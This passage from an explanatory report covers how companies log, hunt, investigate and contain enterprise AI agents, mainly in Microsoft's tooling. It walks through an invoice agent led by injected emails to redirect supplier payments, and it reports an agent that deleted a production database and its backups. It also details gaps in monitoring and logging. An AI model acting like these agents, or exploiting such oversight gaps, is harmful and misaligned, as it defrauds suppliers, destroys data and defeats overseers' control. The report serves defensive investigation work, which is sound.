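| What the agent had read | Email 5521 and the supplier's existing record | Only within the recorded messages, not searchable |
| Policy decision | Allowed under payment rule 3 | No field |
| Approval | Not needed below €5,000 | No field |
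| Links to other entries | Trace, span and parent identifiers | Required |

If a record omits the version, investigators can't tell whether the agent acted under last week's instructions or this week's. If it omits the policy decision, they can't distinguish a call that a check approved from one that ran because the check was down. The record of an approval should include the inputs the approver saw, because approval of a €3,200 payment doesn't cover one of €32,000.

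Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, keeps a different kind of record that fills some of these gaps. For each interaction with a Copilot or another AI application, Microsoft can record the agent's version, the files or emails it accessed, whether a policy restricted that access, and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in any of the files. But Microsoft describes these as records of user interactions, and an email, not a user, starts the invoice agent, so a company should check that the agent's runs produce them. To get the full entry in the table, the company may have to combine two Microsoft logs with the checking service's own log.

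### Joining entries into a trace

An entry for a single step is called a span. Microsoft's *Agent 365 observability concepts* describes a run, meaning one message in and one reply out, as a tree of spans that share a trace identifier. Each span also has its own identifier, and every span except the first has the identifier of its parent. For the invoice agent, a run might produce these:

| Span | Parent | Step |
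|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The whole run |
| 2 | 1 | Model call, which requests the record update |
| 3 | 1 | Tool call: update the record |
| 4 | 1 | Model call, which requests the confirmation email |
| 5 | 1 | Tool call: send the email |
| 6 | 1 | Model call, which returns the final message |

Real identifiers are long random strings. An analyst who finds a suspicious email in span 5 can search for that span's trace identifier and get the rest of the run.

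Microsoft advises developers to place model calls and tool calls directly under the run's first span, so the parent identifiers don't show that span 2 led to span 3. An analyst has to work that out from the times, or from the tool call's identifier if the model's recorded output also contains it. If a developer leaves out the parent identifier or starts a new trace for each tool call, the entries still arrive, but analysts can't easily match a tool call to the email that caused it.

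A conversation identifier links several runs, such as successive messages in one chat. Microsoft tells developers to generate a new identifier for every run if an agent has no conversations. This works for the invoice agent as long as it has no memory. If an email on Monday plants a note in its memory and the agent acts on the note on Thursday, the two runs have different identifiers. The record then shows the connection only if Thursday's entry lists the note among the things the agent had read.

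### OpenTelemetry's common names

Entries from several products are much easier to combine if they use the same names. OpenTelemetry is an open-source framework for collecting this kind of data and exporting it to compatible tools. Agent 365 uses it, and GitHub uses it to record sessions of its Copilot agents, according to the company's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring*.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans, which record individual steps, for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. The conventions also set names for details such as the model's provider and the number of tokens used.

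OpenTelemetry still lists the conventions as "Development". According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced the field for the model's provider, version 1.38 added details of tool calls and version 1.39 added conventions for MCP. As of May 2026, OpenTelemetry had not announced a date for a stable version. The conventions later moved to their own repository. In August, TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, found that they were still in development and had no official release.

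These changes can break searches. In Microsoft's *Agent observability*, the sample entries from November 2025 store the tool's inputs in "gen_ai.tool.arguments", but Microsoft's current reference calls that field "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments". A rule that searches for one name will miss entries that use the other, and an analyst may take the empty result as a sign that nothing went wrong. A company can also have old and new names in use at once, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says existing software should keep its old names until a developer opts in to the new ones.

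Companies also use OpenTelemetry to measure performance, and for that they often keep only a sample of traces. An audit trail needs every trace, because a company that keeps one in ten has a 90 per cent chance of losing any given run it later needs to investigate.

### Whose account made the change?

Suppose three agents and a nightly script all sign in to the customer database with one account, "finance-service". When a supplier's bank details change, the database records only that finance-service changed them, so the record doesn't show which of the four did it. To stop the one responsible, the company has to disable the account, which stops all four.

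When an agent borrows an employee's access, services record its actions under the employee's name because the agent presents the employee's token, a piece of data that proves to a service that a program may act for an account. The company may then blame the employee for the agent's mistake, or a dishonest employee could blame the agent for something they did themselves.

Giving each agent its own identity fixes much of this. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent an identity in Entra, the company's system for accounts and sign-ins. Administrators first approve a blueprint, which Microsoft describes as a template for one type of agent. Every agent made from it has its own identifier and also carries the blueprint's identifier. A company can therefore tell two invoice agents apart, disable one of them, and find every agent built from a faulty blueprint.

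An agent can sign in as itself or on behalf of a user. The invoice agent would sign in as itself, because no user is signed in when the email arrives. An agent that summarises a document for an employee would use a token that identifies both the agent and the employee, so the log can include both names.

Agent 365 also compares the agent identifier in each entry with the identity of the program that sent it, and rejects the entry if they differ. This stops one agent's entries from appearing under another's name. For agents that send their data directly, the developer's code still supplies the other details, including the user and the tool's result. An agent with no Entra registration can appear under free-text identifiers from another system, which are only as reliable as that system.

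Entra also logs agents' sign-ins, which provides a second source for attribution. This logging was still in preview in May 2026, according to *Control 1.7*, part of an unofficial guide to governing Microsoft's agents in financial firms.

Runs that no person starts are still hard to record. Agent 365's format requires the identifier of the human caller, but the invoice agent has no human caller. Microsoft suggests a placeholder for a missing network address but not for a missing person. Naming the agent's owner as the caller would fill the field but wrongly suggest that the owner had requested each payment. No account name identifies whoever wrote the hidden instruction, so the entry must also include the email.

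### From the agent to Defender

According to Microsoft, agents built in Copilot Studio and Foundry automatically send their entries to Agent 365 once a company has a licence or trial. For other agents, developers have to add Microsoft's software development kit or send the data directly. The tooling gateway reports the calls that pass through it. The data then goes to Defender and to Purview, whose audit log stores records for compliance and investigations.

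In Defender, the entries appear in a table called CloudAppEvents, alongside events from other cloud services. Microsoft lists five types for agents:

| Action type | What it records |
|---|---|
| InvokeAgent | A run of the agent |
| InferenceCall | A call to the model |
| ExecuteToolBySDK | A tool call reported by the software kit |
| ExecuteToolByGateway | A tool call reported by the gateway |
| ExecuteToolByMCPServer | A tool call reported by an MCP server |

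The descriptions of the last three are inferred from their names. The invoice run above should produce one InvokeAgent entry, three InferenceCall entries and two ExecuteTool entries. The company must have auditing turned on and Defender connected to Microsoft 365.

Entries can be lost without an error. If the company hasn't assigned a suitable licence to at least one user, Agent 365 discards the data but still returns 200, the web's standard success code. Microsoft's troubleshooting guide warns that "a 200 OK is not proof of ingestion" and recommends waiting about five minutes, then searching for the entries in Defender.

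Smaller mistakes have similar effects. Agent 365 drops a span whose operation has an unrecognised name, such as "inference" instead of "chat". If a run's first span is missing, analysts can still find the tool calls with a query, but the run doesn't appear in the admin centre or in Defender's agent-activity views. Agent 365 also rejects requests larger than 1 MB, which a long email thread might exceed, so the sending program has to split the data and try again. A company can catch most of these problems by running a known task after each update and counting the entries.

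### What administrators change

Suppose the invoice agent starts skipping the payment-terms check on a Wednesday. The record of its actions will contain the payments it got wrong, but the cause may be an edit somebody made to one of its components on Tuesday evening, which would be in a different record.

Microsoft separates authoring events in Copilot Studio from usage events. Authoring events include creating, publishing, sharing and deleting an agent, and changing its authentication settings. Usage events cover people's interactions with the agent. Administrators can also act on an agent from the Microsoft 365 admin centre, for example by blocking or removing it. Microsoft began logging those actions in Purview in late October 2025, under the record types AgentAdminActivity and AgentSettingsAdminActivity (Microsoft, 2025).

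The administrative log didn't cover every agent. In tests for Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026), the engineer Tobias Asböck found entries only for Copilot Studio agents. No entry appeared when administrators blocked one of Microsoft's prebuilt agents or a SharePoint agent. Asböck also couldn't trace the history of an outside company's agent that somebody had deployed by mistake. Microsoft may have extended the log since then. Searches were also sometimes slow. Topedia reports that one search of a 90-day period took three hours and 20 minutes, while another on a different day took seven minutes.

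Administrators can change or disable logging. Copilot Studio records changes to some of an agent's logging settings, and these records are useful to monitor. But an administrator can turn off Purview's audit logs for the whole organisation, or set the text of conversations to expire after zero days. Dehghantanha lists an insider who disables logging among the threats to agents. A company can limit the risk by sending a copy of the log to a system with different administrators.

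### Detecting altered entries

An intruder might leave logging on and edit the entries. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash function turns any data into a short value of fixed length. With a good one, such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value. The logging program computes a value for each entry from the entry itself and the value before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

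Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its value, H is the hash function and h_0 is an agreed starting value. A toy function shows how the chain behaves. Treat each entry as a number, multiply the previous value by 7, add the entry and keep the last three digits, starting from zero. Then change the second entry from 45 to 46:

| Entry | Original content | Original value | Altered content | Recomputed value |
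|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 45 | 885 | 46 | 886 |
| 3 | 300 | 495 | 300 | 502 |
| 4 | 80 | 545 | 80 | 594 |

Entries 3 and 4 are unchanged, but their values differ because each value depends on the one before it. If the intruder edits entry 2 and leaves the stored values alone, anyone who recomputes the chain will find a mismatch from entry 2 onward. Removing an entry from the middle has the same effect.

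An intruder who can write to the log could also recompute every later value, producing a consistent chain that ends in 594. Or they could delete entry 4, leaving three entries that form a valid chain ending in 495. The log alone would reveal neither change, so the company has to keep the newest value somewhere the intruder can't reach. Comparing the log with a saved value of 545 for entry 4 would reveal either change.

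Entries made since the last saved value have no such protection. If a company's agents make a million tool calls a day and the company saves the value every hour, an intruder could rewrite up to about 42,000 entries. Saving it every minute reduces this to about 700.

Routinely deleting old entries also removes the start of the chain. The company can keep the value of the last deleted entry and use it as the new starting value.

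A hash chain protects entries only after the agent program has written them. An attacker who controls that program can write a false entry with a correct hash. An independent record of the same action, such as the customer database's own log, is a better defence against false entries.

### Is it really every action?

The logs contain only the steps that somebody arranged to record. If a coding agent runs a script that deletes 40 files, the software kit may log the command but not the deletions, which only a monitor in the operating system would observe. A log collected inside the agent program probably misses much the same actions as the controls Toyoda and colleagues tested there.

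Developers of custom agents choose which activity data to send. LevelBlue, a security company, points out that registering an agent with Agent 365 produces no activity data by itself, so an agent can appear in a customer's inventory with an empty history. Copilot Studio excludes some channels from its usage log. Microsoft Purview audits other companies' AI applications only if the customer turns on separate pay-as-you-go billing.

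According to Office 365 for IT Pros, Microsoft's audit records for Copilot also once lacked some data about the files Copilot had used, and Microsoft fixed this after somebody reported it.

A search may also come back empty because the record type was misspelled, even if the agent was active. *Control 1.7* warns that some versions of Microsoft's search command return no rows for a record type that doesn't exist, instead of an error. Counting entries can overstate activity, because one action in Copilot Studio may create several entries.

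A record can list every action but leave out the content. Purview's audit log holds an identifier for a Copilot Studio conversation but not its text, which Microsoft stores separately. Many Copilot Studio agents also use Dataverse, a Microsoft database service. *Control 1.7* also reports that from May 2026, Dataverse audit events in Purview no longer include the values before and after a change. If the invoice agent overwrote a supplier's bank details in Dataverse, Purview could show that the record had changed, but the company would have to get the old and new account numbers from Dataverse itself.

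Records also expire at different times:

| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Agent 365's activity data | 30 days |
| Defender data that analysts can query | 30 days, or longer if sent through Sentinel |
| Most Purview audit records | 180 days by default |
| Purview records for Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Entra | One year for users with the E5 licence |
| Purview records with the long-retention add-on | Up to 10 years |

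Suppose an attacker gets the agent to change a supplier's bank details on 1 March, and the supplier asks about a missing payment on 1 May. That is 61 days later, so Agent 365 has deleted its data and Microsoft's standard 30-day search in Defender no longer covers the event. Purview should still have an audit record, though perhaps without the account number. Buying longer retention at that point wouldn't help with existing records, because Microsoft applies a new retention period only to later ones.

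Giving agents their own identities may shorten the time their records are kept. Purview's ten-year option depends on the licence of the user who generated the record. According to *Control 1.7*, Microsoft keeps records made by identities that aren't users, including many agents, for a fixed period of one year. A record of the same action might therefore be kept for ten years if the agent used an employee's account, but only one year if it used its own. A company that needs the records for longer has to export them before they expire.

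The least reliable part of the record is the explanation of why an agent acted. Agent 365 has an optional field for the model's reasoning, but the model generates that text itself, like the planner's stated reason in Microsoft's BCC example, and it may not match what caused the action. EPC Group, a consultancy, says more generally that an event log doesn't establish intent by itself.

Experiments are better evidence of a cause. Investigators can replay the run in an isolated copy of the system, with and without the suspicious email. Because the same input can lead to different outputs, they need to repeat each test several times. If the agent searches for confidential files in nine of ten runs with the email and in none of the ten without it, the email is very probably the cause. But they can do this only if the company has kept the full text of what the agent read and knows which versions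 of the agent and model were running.

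## What are the records used for?

Security teams search the records for trouble that raised no alert, or use them to work out what happened in an incident. Companies also need them to satisfy regulators and to correct their own rules and permissions. Replaying a run to find out what caused an action is an unusual use.

### Hunting for suspicious activity

Hunting means searching the records without waiting for an alert. In Defender, analysts do this in KQL (Kusto Query Language), Microsoft's language for searching logs. Microsoft gives a short example that lists the activity of every agent. The version below lists only the tool calls that one agent made in the past day:

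```
CloudAppEvents
| where Timestamp > ago(1d)
| where ActionType in ("ExecuteToolBySDK", "ExecuteToolByGateway", "ExecuteToolByMCPServer")
| where tostring(RawEventData) has "AGENT-ID"
| project Timestamp, ReportId, AccountObjectId, ActionType, RawEventData
| order by Timestamp asc
```

Each vertical bar passes the results of one line to the next.

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Starts with the table of cloud events |
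| 2 | Keeps events from the last 24 hours |
| 3 | Keeps tool calls, leaving out model calls and the entries for whole runs |
| 4 | Keeps events that contain the agent's identifier, which the analyst types in place of AGENT-ID |
| 5 | Chooses the columns to display |
| 6 | Puts the oldest event first |

The invoice agent normally updates one record per email, so forty updates in a minute would stand out. However, tool inputs aren't searchable, so an analyst can find every email the agent sent but can't filter them by recipient.

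Microsoft's *Configure Defender Advanced Hunting queries for agent activity* recommends saving queries for common investigations, such as a search for model calls that used an abnormal number of tokens. Analysts can then turn the queries that prove useful into standing detection rules.

Microsoft's *Create custom detection rules* explains how to turn a query into a detection rule. The analyst first adds a condition that picks out suspicious results, such as calls to a tool the invoice agent should never use. The analyst then removes the time filter, because Defender sets the period automatically. The results must include the time, the event's ReportId and a column that identifies an affected account, device or mailbox. The query above returns AccountObjectId for this purpose, but the invoice agent has no signed-in user, so the analyst should check that the column isn't empty for its runs.

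The analyst then gives the alert a title and severity and chooses how often the rule runs. The rule's first run covers the previous 30 days. After that, it can run continuously or every 1, 3, 12 or 24 hours. A continuous rule can use only one table and can't contain comments.

A rule can raise at most 150 alerts each time it runs, so a daily rule that matched 1,000 harmless calls could reach the limit before it flagged an attack. A rule can also respond automatically, but only by acting on devices, files, users or emails. If an agent was working through an employee's account, disabling that account would also lock out the employee.

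An event identifies the agent but not the person responsible for it. Analysts can look up that person in AgentsInfo, Defender's inventory of the agents in Agent 365. Microsoft lists columns for each agent's owners, tools, permissions, instructions and method of authentication. Queries written for the table's predecessor, AIAgentsInfo, need updating.

AgentsInfo holds several snapshots of each agent, and Microsoft tells analysts to use the newest one to see the agent's current state. An analyst investigating a past incident needs the last snapshot taken before it, because the owner may have since removed a tool or changed the instructions.

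Van den Daele's query in *Hunt for AI Agent activity with Agent Info* joins the inventory to the events. To do this, it has to extract the matching identifier from longer text in both tables, and look in another field when the usual one is empty. The query leaves out local agents, and its results also omit any other agent whose identifiers don't match.

### Reconstructing an incident

Suppose supplier 2071 complains on 3 December about a missing payment. The invoice agent had changed the supplier's bank account on 1 December to one ending in 4417, which the supplier has never owned.

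Investigators start from the entry for that change and work backwards. They use its trace identifier to find the rest of the run and email 5521, which contained the request for the new account. They then work forwards to find out what else the attacker changed. They search the customer database for the account number and find two more suppliers with the same account. Finally, they look for other emails from the same sender and find one that arrived before the first change.

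| Time on 1 December | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 08:52 | Email 5498 asks when a change needs approval, and the agent replies that nothing below €5,000 does | Mailbox and trace |
| 09:14 | The agent reads email 5521 and changes supplier 2071's account | Trace and customer database |
| 09:31 | The agent reads email 5526 and changes supplier 2088's account | Trace and customer database |
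| 10:05 | The agent reads email 5531 and changes supplier 2093's account, the last affected record | Trace and customer database |

The first suspicious document was an ordinary question about company policy. It contained no hidden instruction, so a text classifier was unlikely to flag it. Its purpose became clear only alongside the three invoices, which were each either just under the limit or well below it.

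The timeline doesn't fully explain why the fraud succeeded. Infosecurity Magazine says security teams should be able to answer several questions from their records, starting with which agent acted and who owns it. For this incident, the entry gives the agent's identifier and version, and AgentsInfo gives the owner.

Investigators also need to know what authority the agent had at 09:14, including its tools and any limits on time or task, because its permissions on 3 December may be different.

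Next, investigators need to know why the company's controls allowed the change. Infosecurity Magazine argues that a separate policy component, rather than the model's reasoning, should decide whether to allow an action and should record the decision, the policy version and any human approval. Here the record shows that payment rule 3 allowed the change. Investigators read the rule and find that it needs fixing because it checks the invoice amount but ignores a change of bank account.

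The record of what the agent read should include where each item came from, when the agent retrieved it and whether the agent saved it to memory. If the agent had saved the new account number, deleting the email wouldn't stop it from using the number again. When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so investigators may have to trace information through several systems.

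Lastly, they need a full list of what changed. The customer database supplies the old and new account numbers for the three suppliers, and the payment system shows whether any money has gone out.

A company can find gaps in its records before an incident. Infosecurity Magazine suggests choosing one agent and one important action it took last week, then trying to answer such questions from existing records alone.

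### Proof for regulators

The law requires some companies to keep records. The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which include those for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and those in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. The invoice agent probably isn't, because Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers.

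The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is on the market and in use.

The Act divides the duty to keep the logs between the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, which must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the retention period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already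 requires.

Microsoft's default settings don't quite meet the six-month minimum, because even Purview usually keeps logs for only 180 days and six calendar months last 181 to 184. A deployer would have to extend the retention period or export the logs.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, without changing the three articles. Systems that enter use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Companies often change their agents' models and tools, so an agent may not stay exempt for long.

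Article 12 lists the fields a log must contain only for certain biometric systems. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from poor delegation or oversight. On this view, a log should also include what the human reviewer did. This is the paper's interpretation, and Article 12's wording doesn't settle the question.

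A company with a retention policy may still be unable to produce its logs. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that mid-sized companies often have such policies but can't prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, already have stricter record-keeping rules. *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, in the US government's online code of regulations (the eCFR), requires them to keep business communications for at least three years and some other records for six. The records must be easy to access for the first two years.

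An electronic system must either keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, so that the firm can recreate the original record, or use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase. The SEC, the US securities regulator, previously allowed only the second option.

The rule doesn't mention AI agents, but existing rules still apply when firms use generative AI, according to the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the industry body that supervises broker-dealers. A firm would presumably have to keep an AI agent's email to a client for as long as an employee's. FINRA also suggests that firms consider storing prompts, outputs and model versions. It warns that an agent's many steps of reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace.

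### Correcting rules and permissions

A company can use records of blocked actions to find rules that are too strict. Suppose a rule blocks emails to any address missing from the customer database, and it stops 50 of the invoice agent's emails in one month. Analysts find that 46 were to real suppliers whose new addresses nobody had entered, and four were to strangers. Instead of blocking every email to an unlisted address or removing the rule, the company could hold these emails until a person approves them.

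Records of allowed actions are useful for testing a new rule. After the fraud, the company might require approval for every change of bank account, whatever the amount. It can first test this rule on the previous month's recorded calls. If the agent updated 600 records and changed the account in 12 of them, staff would have had 12 requests to review, which is manageable. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that Defender's real-time protection logs all outgoing tool calls by Copilot Studio agents in Purview, so the ordinary calls needed for this test should be there. The test also needs each call's inputs, which the company may have to get from another system.

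Records can also help a company reduce what its agents are allowed to do. Microsoft describes ten common mistakes in setting up agents, with queries that find them and ways to correct them. Several concern permissions:

| What the query finds | Possible correction |
|---|---|
| Tools or connections that an agent no longer uses | Review and remove them |
| An agent that uses its maker's credentials | Use each user's own credentials |
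| An agent that can email outside addresses | Restrict the email tool or require approval |
| An agent shared with the whole organisation | Limit who can use it |
| An agent whose owner's account is disabled | Assign a new owner or retire the agent |

An agent that runs with its maker's credentials gives every user the maker's access. In Microsoft's example, a support employee connects a help desk agent to an internal database and turns off authentication because only colleagues will use the agent. This agent has more than half of the ten problems, and Microsoft says security teams seldom get an alert when somebody creates one like it.

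A company shouldn't remove permissions automatically on this evidence. Some of the queries search for 30 days without activity, so a tool that the finance team uses only at year-end would appear unused for most of the year.

### More records than people can read

In the invoice fraud, the records were complete but didn't prevent anything, because nobody examined them until a supplier complained two days later. A simple automatic rule in the customer database could have raised an alert at 09:31, when a second supplier was given the same bank account details as the first. The records were still useful afterwards, because without them the company might have corrected one supplier's details and missed the other two.

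People can't review everything that agents do. At ten seconds each, checking a day's million tool calls would take about 2,800 hours, or a full day's work for 350 analysts. Conversations between agents add to the volume. Infosecurity Magazine reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during one OpenAI evaluation. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take one person about 580 hours.

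Reading a random sample takes less work but seldom finds rare attacks. If ten of a million calls are malicious, a reviewer who reads a 1 per cent sample must read 10,000 calls and has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any of the ten. Small samples are better for estimating how often a monitor makes mistakes.

It makes more sense for people to focus on dangerous actions. Infosecurity Magazine recommends keeping more detailed records for an agent that moves money or changes data than for one that summarises public documents.

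Software can do much of the first reading of these records, using detection rules or a second language model. Microsoft has extended Purview's Insider Risk Management, a product for detecting employees who may be leaking or stealing data, to AI agents, with general release scheduled for June and July (Microsoft, 2026). It combines several signals to assess whether an agent's behaviour is risky, under policies that administrators set, so it could bring an agent to an analyst's attention when no single event would. The announcement gives no error rates, and an analyst couldn't tell from a high risk score alone whether an attack or a mistake was responsible.

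### Private information in the records

A detailed audit trail for the invoice agent contains suppliers' bank details, staff names and the full text of emails. An intruder who gained access to the trail could get all this in one place. Managers could also misuse the trail to watch employees, since an agent's records often include what each person asked it to do.

Redaction reduces the first risk. The company could replace each bank account number with a code calculated from the number and a secret key. The same number would always give the same code, so investigators could still find the three suppliers that shared an account without reading the number. Names and secrets in the text of an email are harder to remove reliably, and redaction might also remove the words that influenced the agent.

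Limiting access helps with both risks. Purview's insider-risk product replaces users' names with pseudonyms by default, restricts access by role and keeps its own audit logs. The EU AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

A company could keep the full text in a separate encrypted store, let analysts open it only with approval, and delete it sooner than the rest of the record. But if a fraud came to light late, investigators might no longer have the text.

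## What can be contained automatically once an alert is raised?

In the invoice fraud, two suppliers first shared a bank account at 09:31. An alert then would have given the company 34 minutes to prevent the third change. An analyst already at a desk might act in time. At three in the morning, or with an agent that makes forty changes a minute, software would have to contain the agent before anyone investigated.

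### Eight ways to restrain an agent

The mildest measure holds a request until a person approves it, and the strongest cuts off the whole machine. Stronger measures usually stop more harm but also more legitimate work, and some destroy evidence.

| Measure | What it preserves for investigators | What it breaks for users |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval | Everything, including the requests on hold | Tasks wait for an approver |
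| Allow reading but not writing | Everything, including the agent's failed attempts to write | Nobody's records get updated |
| Shrink permissions | The agent's memory and its attempts to exceed the new limits | Tasks that need the removed tools or data |
| Revoke credentials | Data on the machine, though sessions with other services end | Everything that uses those credentials |
| Cut network access | Files, memory and failed connection attempts | Online tools, and the model itself if it runs elsewhere |
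| Pause | The agent's state at that moment, if the platform saves it | All the agent's work until somebody resumes it |
| Stop | Logs and saved files, but usually not working memory | Tasks end partway |
| Isolate the machine | Disk and memory, as long as the machine stays on | Everything else on that machine |

The order is only approximate. If several agents share an account, for example, revoking its credentials is worse for users than pausing one agent.

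Mild measures, such as restricting an agent to read-only access, help investigators because the agent keeps revealing what it is trying to do, but they also leave more room for harm. A support chatbot with read-only access can still leak a customer's orders by including them in its reply to an attacker.

A credential can be revoked only at the service that issued it. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an analysis sponsored by BeyondTrust, an identity-security company, which uses the coding service OpenCode as an example. OpenCode told some users that keys for outside model providers had leaked, and users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the account holder could cancel a key with its issuer, and that person might not know about the leak. A company therefore needs a list of every key an agent holds before an incident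 occurs.

Stopping the agent program does not stop scripts it has already started or sub-agents running on a third-party service.

### Asking a person first

An approval step works only if the program holds the tool call, shows a person its exact inputs, and then runs only the call that person approved. If nobody answers in time, the program should cancel the call.

Some actions should require approval even when there is no alert. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an incident in May at PocketOS, which provides software for automotive businesses. An agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database along with its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without user confirmation. A confirmation prompt would probably have prevented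 the deletion.

Approval is less effective against a request that looks legitimate. In the invoice fraud, an approver who only read the email would have seen a plausible invoice and account number. To catch the fraud, they would have had to phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

Reviewers seldom have time for that if requests pile up. The detector in the earlier example raised about 1,010 alerts a day, ten of them correct. Approving or rejecting that many requests would take 17 hours at one minute each, and somebody who has just approved 99 harmless requests is likely to approve the hundredth even if it is harmful. Checking only payments and outgoing emails would cut this to about 20 requests a day, and one person can reasonably handle two phone calls an hour.

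### Microsoft's design of October 2026

On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced a system that would choose among these measures automatically and adjust its choice as an agent's risk changed. The system extends Project Perception, a set of AI agents for security work that Microsoft introduced over the summer. "Red" agents simulate attacks, "blue" agents investigate, and "green" agents fix problems.

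The first component is Dynamic Agent Risk. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions*, it combines signals from identity systems, data, devices, cloud services, networks and the agent's own activity into an assessment that updates as the agent works. The assessment covers the agent's configuration, what the agent can reach, how much damage it could do, and whether its actions are drifting from what the user or organisation intended.

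Those factors measure both the possible damage and the likelihood of misbehaviour. An agent that pays invoices could score highly while working perfectly, and a chatbot under attack could score low because it has access to very little. An analyst needs to know which of the two has risen before deciding what to do.

Dynamic Permissions gives an agent only the authority it needs for an approved task, and that authority shrinks or expires as the task changes or ends. The agent can't get access that its user lacks. These limits reduce the damage even when no alert fires. If the invoice agent's task had covered payment amounts but not bank details, the fraudster's request would have failed.

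Microsoft calls the third component Adaptive Conditional Access, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. When risk changes, it applies restrictions across several products at once. It can block writing but not reading, narrow the data an agent can reach, restrict connections, revoke time-limited access or require approval. At the highest levels of risk, it can isolate the agent's runtime or stop the agent. In Help Net Security's example, an expense agent reads suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated to its task. The system removes its permission to approve expenses but still lets it review them.

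Because agents get their own identities, the system can restrict an agent without locking out the employee it works for.

Guardian Agents supervise all this. They investigate why an agent's risk has changed, then recommend containment or apply it within policies that people set. Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security* quotes Microsoft as saying that they also "watch and moderate every action of every agent, before it happens". This probably means that fixed controls check each action and Guardian Agents adjust those controls, because having a language model judge every tool call would be slow and expensive.

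Much of this was still unfinished at the end of November. On 17 November, Microsoft moved Dynamic Agent Risk to preview and made Perception generally available, but *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) lists only five finished agents. Four are blue agents for triage, investigation, detection rules and threat intelligence, and the fifth, the Recon Agent, is for proactive testing. None has the job of containing another agent. Business Standard reports that playbooks, which are coordinated sets of steps, can start automatically when an incident meets a customer's conditions, though high-impact actions still need approval.

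Some of the simpler controls date back to 2025, when Microsoft announced that administrators could quarantine unapproved agents in Agent 365 and that Entra could block agents that might be compromised.

### Who should control the controls?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, explained the reasoning in an essay nine days before the announcement. Companies give models access to sensitive data and important tasks, but nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or internal settings. A company is still responsible for what its agents do, whatever assurances the model's supplier gives. NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* quotes his conclusion: "We need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it."

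Nadella wants companies to decide what a model has access to and make sure it can't grant itself more access. A second model or an independent mechanism should help verify high-impact actions, and an authorised person should always be able to pause or stop a model mid-task.

Microsoft has an obvious interest in Nadella's argument, since it invests in OpenAI and Anthropic, builds its own models and sells the oversight tools he recommends. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* reports that a TechCrunch writer called the approach surprising and self-serving, but argues that the logic still holds because companies hire outside auditors for the same reason.

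The comparison with auditors is also an argument against Microsoft's own bundle. A company that runs a Microsoft model in Copilot Studio and guards it with Defender gets both the model and its oversight from one supplier. To follow Nadella's principle, that company would connect another supplier's checking service to the webhook or write its own.

Another difficulty is that Guardian Agents are themselves models. Nadella warned against "nested black boxes", which Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags ‘black box’ AI risks* explains as one opaque model monitoring another inside an opaque system. Microsoft's answer is to put fixed controls around the models. That seems sound as long as those controls, and not a Guardian Agent's judgement, limit what can happen.

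### Ten practices from three US agencies

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents with highly capable agents. The agencies use "super intelligence" (SI) for what most people call AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate such agents, though National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that companies deploying the agents can use them too.

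An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. The AI system itself causes the harm, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident somebody attacks a system. Near-misses are defined separately.

The practices fall into five stages. National Law Review covers the first in most detail, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* and Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* describe the rest:

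| Stage | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents minimal access and single-use infrastructure; route network traffic through a monitored gateway; build ways to block or terminate agents quickly; hold drills |
| Detect | Define each agent's permitted scope; plant canaries (bait that reveals an agent is out of bounds); use several monitoring models, ideally from different families |
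| Respond | Cut off the agent automatically; in serious cases suspend similar agents; preserve model weights, environments and logs; revoke credentials; look for hidden ways back in |
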